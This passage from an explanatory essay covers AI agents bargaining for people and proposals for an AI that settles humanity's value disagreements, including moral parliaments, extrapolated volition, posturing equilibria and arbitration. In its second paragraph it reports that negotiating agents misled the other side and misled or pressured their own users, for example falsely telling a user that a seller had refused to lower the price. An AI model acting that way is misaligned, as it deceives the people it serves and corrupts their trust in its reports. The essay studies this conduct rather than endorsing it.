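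These results and de Melo's seem to conflict, but the tasks differed in at least two ways. In the ultimatum game, an unfair instruction takes money from another participant, while a false die report costs only the experimenters. De Melo's participants also had to state the actual offer, so they couldn't leave the machine to choose an unfair one. Vagueness made a large difference to cheating, but it can't explain all of it, since even people who wrote exact rules cheated more than those who reported their own rolls. An ordinary instruction such as "get me the best price you can" is more like setting a dial than naming an offer, so it may encourage an AI negotiator to use tactics that its user would be ashamed to write down.

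Agents can also be dishonest when nobody has asked them to be. Pan and colleagues found that agents with a user made misleading or improper statements to the other side in 5.5% of runs, compared with 2.6% for agents without one. In 14.3% of runs, agents misled or unfairly pressured their own user. One told its user that a seller had refused to lower the price, although the seller had never said so. The rate of misleading or pressuring users ranged from 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to under 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Another GPT-5.6 model judged the runs, so the comparison between companies may not be entirely fair. Dishonesty toward either side was not associated with higher payouts.

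People also instruct their agents differently. In a 2025 marketplace experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra, which Qian and colleagues describe, people wrote instructions for AI agents that negotiated for them. The results varied more than when people negotiated for themselves, so using agents didn't remove the differences between people. Anthropic acknowledges some tension between that finding and its own, in which instructions hardly mattered. The participants in Anthropic's experiment were colleagues who would hand over the goods in person, which may have discouraged the harshest instructions.

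### What an apology is worth in points

Nearly all of these experiments concern prices, chips or points. The jersey dispute comes closest to a conflict over values, because one side can demand an apology. But the apology is worth points like everything else, so a large enough refund can make up for not getting one. An agent that adds up points would accept that trade, while a person who holds something sacred would refuse it and might take the offer as an insult.

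Researchers also decide in advance what each side wants. They can tell that GPT-4.1 mini sold the house too cheaply because they set the seller's limit themselves. If an agent conceded on someone's religious or political values, there would be no agreed way to measure that person's loss. Even in Anthropic's market, where losses could be measured in dollars, the people with the weaker agents didn't notice theirs.

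## How might people behave if an AI will bargain over their values?

The AI agents in those experiments each bargained for one side, usually over money. Some researchers have proposed a much more ambitious role, in which one very powerful system would decide what to do by settling the differences between everyone's values. Nobody has built such a system, but people could start adjusting their behavior as soon as they expected one. How they adjusted would depend on how they thought it would learn what they want and handle people's disagreements.

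### From extrapolated wishes to parliaments

The best-known proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, wanted a superintelligent AI to do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. For example, Fred may ask for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. If the AI knows the diamond is in box B, it should conclude that he really wants box B.

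The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes largely agreed. Strong wishes would count for more than weak ones, so a muddled preference held by 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Preventing something would take less agreement than causing it. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, vegans therefore wouldn't need to seize control of the AI to protect animals, because few other people would care much about being able to hurt them. One of Yudkowsky's aims was to give people no reason to fight over the AI's instructions.

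A "moral parliament" settles disagreements by negotiation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested it for a single person unsure which moral theory is right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She thinks there is a 40% chance that only human welfare matters, a 30% chance that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, a 10% chance that clams matter as well, and a 20% chance that eating pork is simply wrong. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. Pork pie is the first choice of the largest group, but most delegates strongly oppose it. Nobody strongly objects to lentil curry, so the delegates probably settle on that.

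The imaginary delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions to a small minority, which might win the draw. The option with the most votes actually always wins, but the delegates don't know that.

Other writers have applied the idea to whole populations. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes a version of Yudkowsky's proposal in which delegates for billions of people negotiate and vote on what the AI will do. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) discusses using a simulated parliament of stakeholders to steer AI agents, and *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) also favors a parliamentary approach.

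*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt for getting a chatbot to list everyone involved in a situation, simulate how they would negotiate as rational actors seeking mutual benefit, and treat the result as the moral answer.

### Would the cruelest people have the most bargaining power?

According to Arbital, Thomas Cederborg noticed that a parliament of people could give enormous power to anyone who wants to hurt others. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and the other 99% agree on what a good future would be. The majority values that future at 1, the hell at −100, and a future with neither at 0. If the delegates bargain as though one random person's wishes will win, the majority expects 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, so it would do slightly better by letting the 1% use all the world's resources as they liked, provided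 they didn't create the hell.

In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to start negotiations from a random dictator. The example assumes that the 1% sincerely want the hell and aren't just threatening it to get a better deal.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* explains why the parliament is safer when its members are one person's moral theories rather than people. It would be very surprising if one of Kira's moral theories called for another theory to suffer, but among billions of people, some are bound to want others to suffer.

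People who are almost impossible to please could also gain power without wanting to hurt anyone. Some methods add up everyone's preferences after rescaling them to have the same variance, a measure of spread. Suppose there are a million possible outcomes. An ordinary person likes half of them and dislikes the rest. Bob accepts only one and thinks all the others are equally terrible. After rescaling, the gap between good and bad outcomes is 2 units for the ordinary person and about 1,000 for Bob, so he can outvote almost 500 people. With a billion trillion possible outcomes, he could outvote everyone on Earth.

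The obvious fixes also have problems. Removing the lottery would let a united majority of 51% do anything it liked to the other 49%, even if it only slightly preferred to hurt them. Allowing only changes that make nobody worse off may rule out every option if one person thinks an AI that leaves sinners unpunished is worse than no AI, and one sinner objects to being punished. Some such people might drop their objection in return for something else, but the rule fails if even one of them won't. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* suggests giving each person real influence over the AI's goals concerning that person.

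One possible answer, from Yudkowsky's original proposal, is that extrapolation would remove most cruel wishes before any bargaining began. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI doesn't count killing Steve among his wishes. If most cruelty depends on false beliefs or on feelings people wish they didn't have, very few people would still want a hell after extrapolation.

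*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* is more pessimistic. A fanatic who wants to be a better person may want to be more devout and zealous. Someone who believes in an infallible revelation may also reject the idea that learning more should change their mind.

The same work includes a survey in six countries, with 1,084 people in the final analysis. Between 11% and 14% of participants in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, gave all three of these answers: people should create hell if it doesn't exist, "forever" is the right length of extreme punishment, and at least 1% of humanity deserves it. The researchers warn that answers to such abstract questions are unreliable and that their online samples were not representative. The survey also recorded what people want now, while the disagreement is about what they would want after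 extrapolation, which nobody knows how to measure.

### Two groups and one resource

Most people who worry about an AI settlement don't want to torture anyone, but they might be tempted to exaggerate how much they need. Suppose an AI divides a resource between two groups using the Nash solution, a standard rule from bargaining theory that picks the split with the largest product of the two sides' gains. If both groups honestly report that the value of a share equals its size, and one group gets x, the product is x × (1 − x), which is largest when each gets 0.5.

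Now suppose one group says anything below 0.6 is worthless to it, so the AI counts only what that group gets above 0.6. The product becomes (x − 0.6) × (1 − x), which is largest at x = 0.8. If both groups say this, they need 1.2 between them, so there is no deal. The table lists the first group's share and then the second's.

| | Second group is honest | Second group claims to need 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
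| First group is honest | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| First group claims to need 0.6 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0 |

Each group does better by posturing only if the other is honest. If the other group postures with probability p, posturing brings an average share of 0.8 × (1 − p) and honesty brings 0.5 × (1 − p) + 0.2 × p. These are equal when p is 0.6. So in the equilibrium where both groups behave alike, each postures 60% of the time, talks fail 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and the average share is 0.32. If neither could posture, each would get 0.5.

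Bigger claims do more damage. If the groups can claim to need 0.9, a group that makes that claim against an honest one gets 0.95. In equilibrium, each group makes the claim 90% of the time, 81% of talks fail, and the average share is less than 0.1. Small exaggerations are harmless if everyone makes them. Two groups that each claim to need 0.4 still get 0.5 each, but an honest group facing that claim gets only 0.3.

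The AI could also impose a fallback when the groups' claims are incompatible. This can make people less honest but better off. Suppose the fallback gives each group 0.2, and the AI measures an honest group's gains from that level. Each group then postures two-thirds of the time instead of 60%, because a failed negotiation does less harm, but the average share still rises to about 0.37.

### What the AI would go by

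The groups can gain by posturing only because the AI takes their word for what they need. Developers already train language models partly on people's judgments of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that existing versions of this method can reward people for misreporting their preferences. In the worst case, one person who misreports can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad.

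Some rules give nobody a reason to lie about their values. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example, where the AI picks one person at random and does what that person asks. Nobody can gain by asking for something they don't want, so there is no reason to fake extreme values. But the same rule gives people who really have cruel values a lot of power if everyone can bargain before the draw.

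Newberry and Ord set misreporting aside because they can stipulate that the delegates in an imaginary parliament are honest. They can also stipulate that the delegates don't know the lottery is fake. Real people would probably find out. Once a majority knew it would always win, it would have less reason to compromise.

Lying to an AI that could read people's extrapolated wishes would be pointless, but people who doubted that it could might posture anyway. Even those who trusted it might try to change what they really wanted. The AI would also need to know people's actual values before it could discount their claims, so the human evidence on posturing is most relevant to systems that rely on surveys, votes, ratings or negotiations.

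### High claims when the AI takes people's word

High opening demands tend to get negotiators better prices partly because the other side doesn't know their limit. An AI that relied on people's statements wouldn't know their limits either, but one that had seen years of someone's choices would know much more, and a claim that contradicted those choices should influence it less.

People would probably overstate how much they care if they think the AI will take their word, and do so less if they think it will check. Some evidence supports the first claim, since high demands win better deals in human bargaining and people cheat more readily when they can give a machine a vague goal. The second claim is an inference. To test both, researchers could ask people about their values before an AI divides real money between causes they support, telling some that it will use only their answers and others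 that it will also use their past donations. The prediction would be wrong if both groups gave equally extreme answers.

### Demands that nobody can walk away from

In the factory experiment, angry or suspicious buyers could end the talks by walking away. If an AI imposes a settlement on everyone, an angry group can't block the deal by leaving, so making a tough demand is less risky.

The closest human parallel is compulsory arbitration, in which a third party imposes a settlement when negotiators can't agree. Suppose one group demands 90% of a resource, the other offers it 30%, and the arbitrator splits the difference by awarding it 60%. If the first group had lowered its demand to 70%, it would have received only 50%. Negotiators who expect this have a reason not to concede, and researchers call the resulting reluctance the chilling effect.

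In the experiment in *The impact of compulsory arbitration on bargaining behavior*, about 10% of negotiations ended in a dispute when there was no arbitration. One in three did when an arbitrator could choose any award. Under final-offer arbitration, where the arbitrator must choose one side's last offer, disputes increased only slightly and equal splits rose to 80% of cases.

In another experiment, there were at least as many disputes under final-offer arbitration as under the ordinary kind (Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues, 1990, *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates*). Disputes were less common when the arbitrator's award was harder to predict, probably because negotiators disliked the risk. The published version (Farber, Currie and colleagues, 1992) also reports fewer disputes when disputes cost more money. An AI whose decisions were free and easy to predict would remove both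 reasons to settle early.

Some evidence supports the prediction that groups will concede less to each other if they expect an AI to compromise between their final positions. That evidence comes from disputes over money, so applying it to values is an inference. The prediction would be wrong if groups reached their own agreements just as often with such an AI available as without one.

A group that expected to lose might still reject the whole arrangement by voting against it, refusing to obey it or sabotaging it, so some of the anger that now ends negotiations might go into politics instead. This is also an inference, and it would be wrong if people who thought an AI's settlement was unfair were no more willing to resist it than people who thought it was fair.

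### Promises that an AI can enforce

Leaders with strong reputations for madness seem to have gained little from their threats, perhaps because their opponents expected to be attacked even if they gave in. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that superintelligent AI could enable "iron-clad contracts" between parties who don't trust each other. Such contracts could make extreme threats more effective by guaranteeing that opponents who give in won't be attacked.

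In the border example, the target had no reason to give in to a leader who was always dangerous, because its expected loss was 10 if it refused and 11 if it gave in. If an AI could guarantee peace after a concession, the expected loss from giving in would fall to 2. The target should then hand over the province, even though the leader would be just as dangerous if defied.

Enforceable promises would help moderate people too. In Forethought's example, a minority cares about the welfare of digital beings and most people don't care much either way. The minority could pay the others to treat such beings well, and a reliable contract would make the trade easier. But someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat many of them unless an animal lover paid. Forethought isn't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that such a system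 would last.

The prediction that people will gain more from extreme threats if deals are enforced is an inference. Researchers could test it with a game in which one player can threaten to destroy another's money, and a computer sometimes guarantees that the threat will end once the target pays. If targets paid no more with the guarantee than without it, the prediction would be wrong. An AI could also refuse to enforce deals obtained by threats, and its guarantee would then mostly help people who trade honestly.

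### More posturing than the theory predicts

In the laboratory, people made aggressive demands more often than the theory predicted when some opponents were computer programs that never compromised and nobody could walk away. In other experiments, people demanded less when they could leave or had time to practice.

The conditions that encouraged posturing could persist in an AI settlement over values. Some people really do refuse to compromise, and others could imitate them. Nobody could leave the settlement, and people might get only one chance to state their values, so they couldn't learn from a failed attempt. In the two-group example, sincere hardliners shouldn't change the overall rate of hardline demands, 60%, as long as they make up less than 60% of the groups, because the others should posture less often to compensate. The experiments suggest that people may not reduce their posturing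 enough.

We can therefore reasonably expect the rate of high claims in a one-time settlement to be above 60%, though this is an inference from mixed evidence. Researchers could test it by having people play the two-group game once for real money, with a few known hardliners among them. The prediction would be wrong if 60% or fewer claimed to need the larger share. If the rate were high at first but fell over repeated rounds, a trial settlement that people knew didn't count might reduce posturing in the real one.

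### Values that harden before the talks begin

Leaders can help make an issue sacred, as Iran's may have done with nuclear energy, but they need time to persuade people before a settlement. If people knew about an AI settlement years in advance, leaders would have that time and a new reason to use it.

Such a campaign could work even against an AI that detects lies, because the people it persuaded would mean what they said. Extrapolation might undo the change if people would give up the new value once they learned why their leaders had promoted it. But Yudkowsky wanted the AI to count only the desires that people would want it to count, and a group that had hardened its values on purpose might want to keep them.

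No experiment has tested the prediction that groups will make more issues sacred if they expect an AI to settle them, so it remains an inference. A city could test this by announcing that an AI would settle a randomly chosen set of local disputes next year and the council would settle the rest. If surveys before and after the announcement showed that absolute refusals rose no more on the AI's issues than on the council's, that would count against the prediction.

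An AI might try to win over people with sacred values by offering them compensation. There is survey evidence that material offers can make such people angrier, at least when the offers come from governments or the United Nations. It is unclear whether they would react the same way to an AI, because the insult may depend partly on who offers the money. Researchers could test this by attributing the same peace deal, with and without money, to either an AI or a foreign government. If adding money to the AI's version made people with sacred values no angrier, the backfire effect would not carry over to AI.

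Symbolic concessions might work better, but an AI would have trouble making them. It could transfer money on a group's behalf, but an apology might mean little unless the people in the group made it themselves.
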